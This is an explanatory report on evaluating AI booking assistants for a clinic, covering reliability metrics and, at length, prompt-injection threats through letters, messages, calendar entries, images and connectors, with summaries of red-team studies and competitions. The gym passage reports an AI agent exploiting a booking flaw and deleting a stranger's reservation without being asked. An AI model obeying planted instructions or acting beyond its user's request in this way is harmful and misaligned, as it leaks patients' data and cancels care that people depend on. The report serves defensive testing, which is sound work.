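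In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran newer models on both sets of tasks to find out how much the results depend on the software around the model. They added software that tracks progress, checks whether each change took effect and enforces permissions. On the administrative tasks, this raised Qwen3.7-Max's chance of succeeding at least once in three tries from 25.2% to 48.1%, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 26.7% to 10.5%. Without the added software, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on the PhysicianBench tasks by the same measure, while Liu and colleagues had reported 57.4%. The two teams may calculate the measure slightly differently, but a 19-point gap for the same model on the same tasks is a good reason for a hospital to test the whole product it intends to run rather than rely on the model's published score.

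These benchmarks mostly test the model on tasks a clinician or clerk would do. They are good evidence of whether a model can write correctly to a record system, but weaker evidence of whether it can reschedule an appointment for a patient who changes their mind halfway through.

### The same request, many times

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different tool calls on different runs. If an assistant does a task correctly with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *pᵏ*. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

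*τ-bench* introduced the pass^k measure for agents, which is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%. Pass@k suits software development, where a programmer can run the tests and keep whichever attempt works, but it suits a clinic badly because, after a wrong cancellation, the slot may go to another patient before anyone tries again.

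The drop occurs in both old and new models. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o fell from 61% in one run to 25% over eight on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 fell from 46.3% to 28.0% on PhysicianBench, and the more recent GPT-6 Sol fell from 61.3% to 40.0% in *BizAgentBench*.

These drops are smaller than the formula predicts from the average score, because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. For GPT-6 Sol, the formula gives 0.613³, or only 23%. Suppose an assistant always does nine tasks out of ten correctly and always fails the tenth. Its average is 90%, and over eight runs it still gets 90% of the tasks right every time. An assistant that fails each task at random one time in ten has the same average but gets only 43% of them right every time. If a task always fails, the clinic can give it to staff. Random failures are harder to manage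 because nobody knows in advance which patient they will affect. A supplier should therefore report results for each task over several runs, not just one average.

An assistant can get the same score on repeated runs even when its actions differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders themselves. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model set to give fairly random output, 43 tasks produced an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28 it changed the content, such as the dose or the substance to test for. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave the same failing verdict all five times, so the score showed none of this variation. The team used only two small models, with pass rates of 31% or less, and warns that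 the rates do not carry over to other systems. A clinic can still use the method by replaying each scenario and comparing the actual bookings, not just the number of passes.

### Ordinary errors that can harm a patient

A pass rate counts every failure equally, although a patient who gets no answer about parking loses only a few minutes and other mistakes can delay treatment.

An assistant may act on the wrong patient's record. Portal software can largely prevent this by taking the patient's identity from the login session. Telephone agents and staff assistants have to search for the patient, and two people may share a surname and a date of birth. If the booking is made for the wrong person, the patient who called has no appointment, and a clinician may later prepare for the visit using someone else's history. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Klang and colleagues in which clinical agents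 acted without noticing patient-identity errors. The test database should therefore include twins, namesakes and a parent and child with the same name. Tang and Wang provide a useful scoring rule, under which a model that finds the right evidence but attaches it to the wrong patient does not get full marks.

An urgent referral can get lost without anyone noticing. Suppose a family doctor asks for a cardiology visit within two weeks, and Larkfield's assistant offers the patient a convenient slot in two months. The appointment book shows a booked visit, so staff have no reason to look again. The assistant may also write that it has sent a referral when it has not. A test should check that the referral is in the record and that the appointment falls within the time limit. It should also check whether the assistant makes sure its own changes went through. All eight models that Tang and Wang tested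 scored between 0.28 and 0.39 out of 1 for this kind of checking on the administrative tasks, without added software.

A patient may mention an emergency while asking for something else, for example by saying that her chest has felt tight since the morning when she asks for an earlier appointment. The assistant has to deal with the symptom before the booking. CareConnect's phrase search works the same way every time, and a reviewer can read the list of phrases, but it finds only the wordings that its developers thought of, in English and Arabic. If the same people write the test scenarios, they will tend to use the same wordings, and the assistant will do better in the test than in live use. Triage nurses would write better scenarios because they know how patients describe symptoms. They should also include some false alarms, such as a question about preparing for a chest scan, because an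 assistant that sends every such patient to the emergency department also causes problems.

Finally, the assistant may open the right record and misread it. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search FHIR records, points out that a medication request shows only that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. Likewise, a result marked as entered in error is not a negative result. A test that scores only tool calls would pass an assistant that finds an order for a tetanus vaccine and tells the patient she has had the vaccine, because the calls themselves were correct.

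### Error rates in live use

Live services mostly publish figures on how much work the assistant does. Ochsner, MUSC and PolyAI report usage without an error rate, and Catholic Health's containment rate does not show whether callers got the right appointment.

A clinic can measure its own failure rate by drawing a random sample of conversations each week and comparing what each patient asked for with the appointment book and the patient's record. The sample should include conversations that the patient abandoned. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a patient who doesn't know about a referral cannot complain that it is missing. If the live failure rate matched CareConnect's 8.2%, a sample of 300 conversations would contain about 25 failures. At 1,000 requests a day, the clinic could find out within its first week whether the test results were a fair guide to live performance.

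## How an outsider can misuse the assistant

An outsider here is anyone with no right to the data they want to see or the change they want to make. This includes strangers, callers posing as patients, and signed-in patients trying to open another person's record. Unlike the patients in a functional test, who want the assistant to succeed, an outsider may want it to open somebody else's file, cancel all of a day's appointments or give a doctor false information.

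An outsider can misuse the assistant by impersonating someone else or by planting text with instructions that the model reads and follows. Hospitals have long experience with impostors, but planted text is a newer problem, and suppliers cannot fix it the way they fixed a similar flaw in older software.

### Why a letter can act as an instruction

The older flaw is SQL injection, which underlies David C's comparison of language models with databases. Security specialists have known about it for nearly 30 years. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a clinic's website has a box for searching by surname, and the program pastes whatever the user types into a database command. Someone could type a "surname" that the database runs as a further command, and so copy or change the whole database. The repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command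 with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever is in the gap as a surname.

A language model has no such gap, because everything reaches it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can put a label in front of a referral letter marking it as information only, but the label is made of tokens too. It makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the letter, but the model still might. Training a model to give priority to the developer's instructions has the same limitation. David C is most wary of filters that search for known suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

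He thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had added databases to websites faster than they adopted the fix. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of breaches now, and this time developers have no equivalent fix.

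Partial protection is worth having, but it is weaker against someone who can try many times. If a model follows the instructions in only 1 planted letter in 100, a sender who gets letters into 500 files can expect about five to work.

### Entry points and the tools they reach

Larkfield's software gives the model all five tools on every run, so a planted sentence could in principle trigger any of them, whichever entry point it came through. The entry points differ in who can use them and which tools would be most useful to that person.

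| Entry point | Who can use it | Most useful tools | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A signed-in patient, an impostor or a caller | All five | Disclosure, blocked slots, a false message to staff |
| Portal message | A patient, a parent or carer, or someone with their password | Read summary, send message | Disclosure, a false statement in the file |
| Referral letter or scan | Anyone whose letters the clinic files | Read summary, send message, cancel | Disclosure, a lost appointment |
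| Calendar entry | Anyone who can fill in a booking form or send an invitation | Cancel, book | Mass cancellation through a staff assistant |
| Image | A patient or an outside imaging provider | Send message | A false finding in a note |
| Third-party connector | The other company, its users, or someone who breaks in | All five | Disclosure, possibly at many clinics at once |

The harm also depends on whose access rights the model is using when it reads the text. If an assistant with a staff member's rights reads a planted letter, the letter can affect every patient whose records or bookings that staff member can access, not just the patient whose file contains it.

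### The conversation, and the note it leaves behind

The best-documented medical case of manipulation through conversation involves Doctronic, a US telehealth company whose AI system renews routine prescriptions in a pilot approved by the state of Utah. In January 2026 Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, got Doctronic's public chatbot to accept false medical guidance and then triple the dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard says it reported the flaws twice that month and that Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket both times.

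Most of the changes disappeared when the session ended. But altered content could remain in the note that the chatbot sends to a clinician for approval, according to SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*, which summarises a report by The Register. The false dose would then reach the clinician in the usual format of a clinical record.

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that Mindgard had not tested the system used in Utah. That system reads the patient's medicines from their record and can only renew existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs at the same dose. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) quotes him on the chatbot's output: "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". He also told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programmes, and that a licensed physician reviews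 every prescription outside the pilot. Utah's Office of AI Policy agreed that the findings do not reflect the pilot system.

If the Utah system works as Pavelle describes, an outsider could not raise a dose there by deceiving the model, because ordinary software applies the limits. Mindgard's tests cannot settle whether it works that way, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, said the company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Pavelle's account is less reassuring about the note, because a physician would probably question a tripled opioid dose but might well miss a smaller change, such as a deleted allergy.

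Review can fail even when the reviewer notices the problem. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, from the newsletter rationals, describes how a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI tool named Annie had written a summary saying he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina, when he had been to hospital with tonsillitis. According to the NHS, a staff member spotted problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. Nobody had attacked the tool, but a planted false entry could get past review in the same way.

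Larkfield's assistant cannot write clinical notes, but it can send messages to staff. A patient who wants an earlier appointment might get it to tell the reception desk that a doctor has approved an urgent visit. Staff may trust that message more than one from the patient, because it comes from the clinic's own system.

### Passing as someone else

An impostor who has a stolen portal password, or who can correctly answer a telephone agent's questions, can use all five tools without deceiving the model or making any tool malfunction. The harm can be serious even when the access covers only one patient. A former partner, for example, could learn when and where the patient's next appointment is.

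Asking the user to confirm each change gives no protection against an impostor, because the impostor would be the one confirming. It is more useful against planted text, because the request goes to the real patient, who may question why a visit is being cancelled.

### Messages, letters and calendar entries

Portal messages, like letters, reach the model through the record summary. An outsider's message can make an assistant leak private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, had a flaw that let an outsider do this with one email. The data at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats. The security company Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) describes this as the first documented attack on an AI agent in which the victim did not have to click on anything.

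Microsoft told Fortune (2025) in June that it had fixed the flaw and that its customers were unaffected and did not need to act. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft is best placed to know whether anyone exploited the flaw because it runs the service, but it has an interest in saying that nobody did, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The researchers demonstrated a serious leak, and there is no public evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw.

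In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together make such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Larkfield's assistant meets all three. The record summary gives it both private data and text from outside, and the messaging tool can send data out. If that tool accepts any recipient, a sentence planted in the outside text could make the assistant send a patient's diagnoses to a stranger.

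The messaging tool creates a further problem because its messages may become part of the patient's file. A planted sentence could make the assistant send a message that repeats it, and the model would then read the sentence again in the patient's next session. If the assistant can write to other patients, the sentence could spread to their files too.

People with no account at the clinic can reach the assistant through referral letters. Armitage, a general practitioner, describes agents that read incoming correspondence, arrange tests and book appointments, and warns that an attack could expose a practice's entire database. That would require the assistant to have access to all patients' records. Even a letter that can affect only one patient may sit in the file for weeks until that patient next uses the assistant. By then, staff may no longer connect a lost appointment with the letter.

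Outside healthcare, people with something to gain have already planted instructions for AI systems in documents. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two court cases. In Brazil, lawyers put an instruction to the court's AI system in a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer hid text in his filings instructing any AI reviewer to side with him. The court, which said it did not use AI to review filings, withdrew his right to file electronically. Hiding text in a document takes little skill, and a patient who wants an earlier operation or a particular diagnosis on file has a similar motive.

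Calendar entries can also carry an outsider's instructions. Larkfield's booking form might have a box for the reason for the visit, which a staff assistant reads the next morning when it summarises the day's list. Because the assistant has the rights of a member of staff, instructions typed into that box could lead it to cancel other patients' visits.

A calendar invitation can also give software access that nobody intended. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter meeting assistant joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the list, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The email disclosed patient information even though no attacker was involved.

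### Images

Many hospitals receive scans from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, and patients may upload photographs of a rash or a wound. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether such images could carry instructions. They asked four models to describe CT scans, ultrasound pictures, photographs of skin, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added text intended to make the model report that nothing was wrong. They put some of this text in the request and some in an image, where it could be too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

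All four models were susceptible. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Faint text was about as effective as clear text against GPT-4o but less effective against Claude. The team tried telling the models to answer ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first answer. These measures failed for three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

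The experiment tested models from 2024 on anonymised images, without a record system or any tools. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of visibly suspicious lesions, so they were already unfit for diagnosis. The study is therefore early evidence that an image can carry an instruction, but the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that newer models have also failed similar tests with hidden instructions.

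Larkfield's assistant reads only text. If the clinic let it open attachments or scanned letters directly, an instruction in an image could trigger the same five tools as one in a letter. The harm most like the one in the experiment would be a message wrongly telling a doctor that a scan is normal.

### Third-party connectors

When an assistant uses a connector, text from another company's application enters the model's input. Larkfield does not control who can write in that application. An outsider may also be able to trick the model into sending data out through the connector, even if the clinic has restricted its own messaging tool.

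A supplier with weak security can expose a hospital's records even if nobody deceives the hospital's own assistant. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes such a case in an AI note-taking product used for more than two million patients a week. The product read imported records and referral letters, and text planted in them could make the model produce output that a second, badly protected service then processed. This could expose two weeks of consultation transcripts and the credentials for connected systems, including Epic. The product held several recognised security and privacy certifications.

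Outsiders cannot check HiddenLayer's account because it does not name the product or include a reply from the supplier. HiddenLayer also sells protection against this kind of attack. The account has "breach" in its title, but it describes a weakness that the company's own researchers found and reports no theft by anyone else. Stolen credentials are still a real risk, because someone who has Larkfield's credential can send requests straight to the EHR, bypassing the limits built into the five tools. Only the credential's scope and the EHR's own checks would then restrict those requests.

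### Cancelled visits and blocked slots

Booking systems can also be damaged without loss of private data. The closest live example comes from a gym in Australia. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked an AI agent to book him a class. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on Claude, found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent removed the person in first place, although Andrew had not asked it to.

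IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that an AI agent cancelled a stranger's reservation and could not restore it. Nobody had deceived the model, but the booking system did not check whether the reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. Larkfield's cancellation tool needs its ownership check to prevent such cancellations. Without it, someone making ten cancellations a minute could remove 600 visits in an hour. The clinic could restore them from its log, except where other patients had since taken the slots.

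Blocked slots are harder to recognise because each booking is valid on its own. If cardiology has 40 free slots over the next two weeks, a program that makes two bookings a minute fills them in 20 minutes. Patients who need an appointment then find none, and the clinic may not discover the problem until nobody arrives. Patient-bound access does not prevent this unless the software also limits how many appointments one patient can hold. Booking speed alone will become a less reliable warning sign as more patients use their own agents to book.

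### What has happened to patients

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on a live hospital booking assistant. In October 2026, Bettelheim said experts think an outsider could take over a physician's agent, but cited no case. The findings on Doctronic, Copilot and medical images all come from researchers. *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Mindgard also manipulated Heidi, a note-taking tool used in New Zealand's emergency departments, though Heidi's maker disputes that this amounts to a vulnerability.

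The incidents known to have affected patients were mistakes by staff or software. They include the cases in Ontario and London and one at Tahoe Forest Health System in California, which learned in September 2026 that an employee had entered identifiable emergency department records into ChatGPT to analyse them. The health system is notifying the patients, according to Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026).

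The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Assistants that can change bookings are still fairly new, and criminals have easier ways to steal hospital data. A hospital could also miss a small attack. If a planted letter makes an assistant cancel one visit, the cancellation looks ordinary in the appointment book, and the patient who turns up will probably blame a clerical error.

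## Testing against an adversary, and what functional tests miss

Before an assistant goes live, a hospital can use adversarial testing to learn how it behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. Testers attack a copy of the assistant that holds only invented patient records, and they count how often they reach their goal.

### What the test has to specify

That count is hard to interpret unless the testers also state what they wanted, what they knew and how often they tried. At Larkfield, a test of the referral letters could look like this:

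| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant send a patient's diagnoses to an outside recipient |
| Entry point | The text of one referral letter in the patient's file |
| Knowledge | The sender knows that the assistant can send messages, but has not seen its instructions |
| Tries | 200 letters, and the tester sees the result of each before writing the next |
| Success | The log shows a message to an outside recipient that contains at least one diagnosis |
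| Comparison | The same patient requests with ordinary letters in the file |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within a stated number of tries. A change in any row can change this rate.

An attacker who knows more usually succeeds more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which groups of AI agents attacked other models through planted text. In 73 of 100 invented scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries when the attackers could not see its written reasoning. When they could, it did so in 61. Larkfield's instructions to its model could leak, so a cautious tester would repeat the test with full knowledge of them.

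The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models through planted text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out a harmful action and also hid it in its final answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because it hid the action in only about half of those cases. Larkfield would want the higher figure, because a cancelled visit harms the patient whether or not the final answer mentions it.

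The success rate of attacks also depends on whether testers count attempts or scenarios, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure. In the same competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate in the competition. Yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%.

The comparison with ordinary letters is needed because a model that does nothing also resists every attack. The AI developer Reflection tested eleven models with planted text for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In one set of tasks, attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 4.6% of the time, but the model completed just 21.7% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it.

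### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

The easiest adversarial test to run uses a fixed list of prewritten attacks. Reflection simplified this further by using a single planted message, with the same template for every model. In 949 attempts per model, the message never worked on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it worked on GLM-5.3 0.1% of the time.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same three models with agents that used the result of each attempt to adjust the next. Within 150 attempts, the agents succeeded in 95 of the 100 scenarios against Kimi K3 and in 99 against each of the other two models.

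The two tests used different goals as well as different attackers. The agents had to trigger an action unrelated to the user's request but not necessarily harmful, such as recording somebody's vital signs when the user had asked for a tutoring session. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to forward a security code, the kind of goal Reflection used. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of goals. Even so, a buyer who saw only the near-zero rates would have had no indication of the later result. Reflection warns that 0% means none of these attempts succeeded, not that the failure rate is zero.

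The difficulty of a list of attacks also depends on where the attacks came from, and even a list of thousands can be an easy test if its attacks have worked only on weak models. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models.

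Published defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past 12 of them, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because a clinic can run the same one after every software update and see at once if something has become worse. A high attack success rate on an old list also shows that the assistant is poorly defended. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and most researchers keep their attack programs private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues also found that when their strongest attacker could add to its strategies after each success, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 tries fell from about a third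 to 5%.

### A medical test with 216 conversations

Doctors in South Korea ran one of the few adversarial tests with medical content. Lee, Jun and colleagues published it in JAMA Network Open in December 2025 as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's third message before it reached the model. The attack succeeded if the model's next main recommendation was unsafe. In the most dangerous scenarios, this meant recommending a drug such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

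The main experiment tested three small, cheap models. A second experiment, in October 2025, tested three of the leading models at the time, using a refined attack and only the thalidomide scenario.

| Model | Scenarios | Attacked conversations | Attacks that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 36 | 30 | 83.3% |
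| All three small models | 12 | 108 | 102 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The main totals add up. Twelve scenarios, three models and three runs of each make 108 conversations with an attack, and an equal number without one brings the total to 216. The breakdown by severity is inconsistent, because the methods section lists four scenarios of high harm and five of extremely high harm, which should give 36 and 45 conversations, but the results section reverses these figures. The two labels may have been swapped, in which case the success rate in the most dangerous scenarios was 93.3%, not 91.7%. The paper also reports four unsafe recommendations in the conversations without an attack, but its breakdown by type of scenario lists only one.

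These slips don't affect the main result. The repeated runs are a bigger limitation, because the 108 conversations come from only 12 situations. For example, when Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs, that was closer to one finding than to three. The second experiment is smaller still. If an attack's true success rate were 55%, a tester would see five successes in five runs about once in every 20 experiments.

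Two turns after the main recommendation, the model was still giving the manipulated advice in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). A patient who asked a follow-up question about safety would often have received the same bad answer.

For a booking assistant, the study has two gaps. The models had no tools, so it measured what they would say, not what they would do to a record. Lee and colleagues also had an unusual entry point in mind, malicious software in the patient's browser that alters messages on their way to the model. At Larkfield, an attacker with that much control could probably press the portal's cancel button directly. The study is good evidence that planted text can change a model's medical advice, even when the model would otherwise answer safely. It does not estimate how often planted text would lead an assistant to cancel a visit.

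### Competitions and newer models

The competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested models that could use tools. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

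Participants could type to the assistant directly or plant text in material that it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised change, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The success rate per attempt was only about 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million), probably because a session often contained several attempts.

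The organisers then kept 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of scenarios.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do better. The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, drew about 272,000 attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. For assistants that call tools, as Larkfield's does, the rate was 4.82%. Progress explains only part of the fall from 27.1% to 4.82%, because the later competition counted single attempts and usually required the attack to be concealed as well as to succeed.

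A benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions, gives a cleaner comparison. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results for several models on it. The chance that an attacker gets through within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The other figures in this table come from the experiment at Google DeepMind and are not comparable with the Gray Swan results.

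| Model | Test | Tries | Attacks got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 150 | 13% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 320 | 34% of scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | Google DeepMind | 150 | 95% of scenarios |

DeepMind ran the experiment and also developed the model that did best in it, which is a reason for some caution. But the agents built up their strategies by practising against an older Gemini model, which should have put the Gemini family at a disadvantage.

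Planted text remains more effective than direct attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for planted text, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate for planted text was about 75 times as high. A clinic that tests its assistant only by typing to it would miss the kind of attack more likely to succeed.

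How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Hospitals whose assistants work through the EHR's screens should ask for test results from graphical interfaces. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published by The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 test scenarios for web browsers.

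### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

As with missed emergencies in a functional test, a run of failed attacks can only put an upper limit on the true success rate. If 300 attacks all fail, the result is just compatible with a true rate of 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After *n* tries without a success, the true rate could be as high as roughly 3/*n*. Reflection's 949 failed attempts against Kimi K3 are therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, at which 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 47% of the time.

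Real tries are not independent, and published figures show how much difference this makes. The table uses the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5 and 4.8, VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5, from *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured | If tries were independent |
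|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower because scenarios differ, just as tasks do in repeated functional tests. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 200 tries at each scenario the attacker has broken 49% of them, compared with 87% if every scenario had a 1% rate. The lower figure offers little reassurance to a single clinic, which runs one assistant and doesn't know which half it is in. If it is in the vulnerable half, the chance of a break after 200 tries is 98%.

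Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth try than on the first, and the formula doesn't include this effect.

A more serious problem is that the 3/*n* rule treats the tries as a random sample of all the attacks the assistant will ever face. A test of 300 English referral letters is at best a sample of English referral letters. It doesn't cover portal messages, letters in Arabic, text in an image, a connector that the clinic adds next year, or better attackers. When Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon in the DeepMind experiment, it failed in all 100 scenarios, with 150 tries for each. By the rule, 15,000 failures should mean an attack success rate below 0.02%. Gemini 4 Argon then took over as the attacker, with the same target and the same number of tries, and broke 13 of the 100 scenarios.

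### The two kinds of test side by side

A functional test can use a random sample of the requests the assistant will receive, or approximate one, because ordinary patients aren't trying to make it fail. An attacker chooses requests for that purpose, and most of the other differences between functional and adversarial testing follow from this.

| | Functional test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
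| Who chooses the inputs | Testers who imitate ordinary patients | An opponent who looks for inputs that cause a failure |
| Which result matters | The average over likely requests | The worst case that the opponent can find |
| When testing stops | After the last scenario on the list | When the tester succeeds or runs out of tries |
| What counts as failure | The patient doesn't get what they asked for | Someone gets data or a change to which they have no right |
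| What a clean result means | Errors are probably rare for similar requests | This tester found nothing with this many tries |

Adversarial testing is hard to plan because it has no natural stopping point. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate against nearly every model. With Gemini 4 Argon, increasing the number of tries from 150 to 320 raised the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 34.

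CareConnect passed 91.8% of its functional scenarios, but none of its five test categories contains an attack. Even the safety category covers only patients who mean no harm. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether a planted letter could make the assistant cancel a visit.

Adding attacks to the same score as a sixth category would not solve this. If the testers had added 30 attacks and the assistant had failed every one, its overall pass rate would have dropped only from 91.8% to 87.9%. A reader of the summary would think the product was slightly weaker, even though anyone who tried could have misused it. A hospital should ask for the attack results separately, broken down by the attacker's goal and entry point.

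An assistant can also keep doing its ordinary work while an attack succeeds. In one of Reflection's two sets of tasks, attacks using planted text succeeded in 45.4% of attempts against a model named Inkling 1T. The model still completed 75.0% of users' own tasks under attack, compared with 76.7% without attacks. Testers who checked only whether users got what they asked for would hardly have noticed a difference. Larkfield's patient may likewise get the right appointment while her diagnoses go to a stranger.

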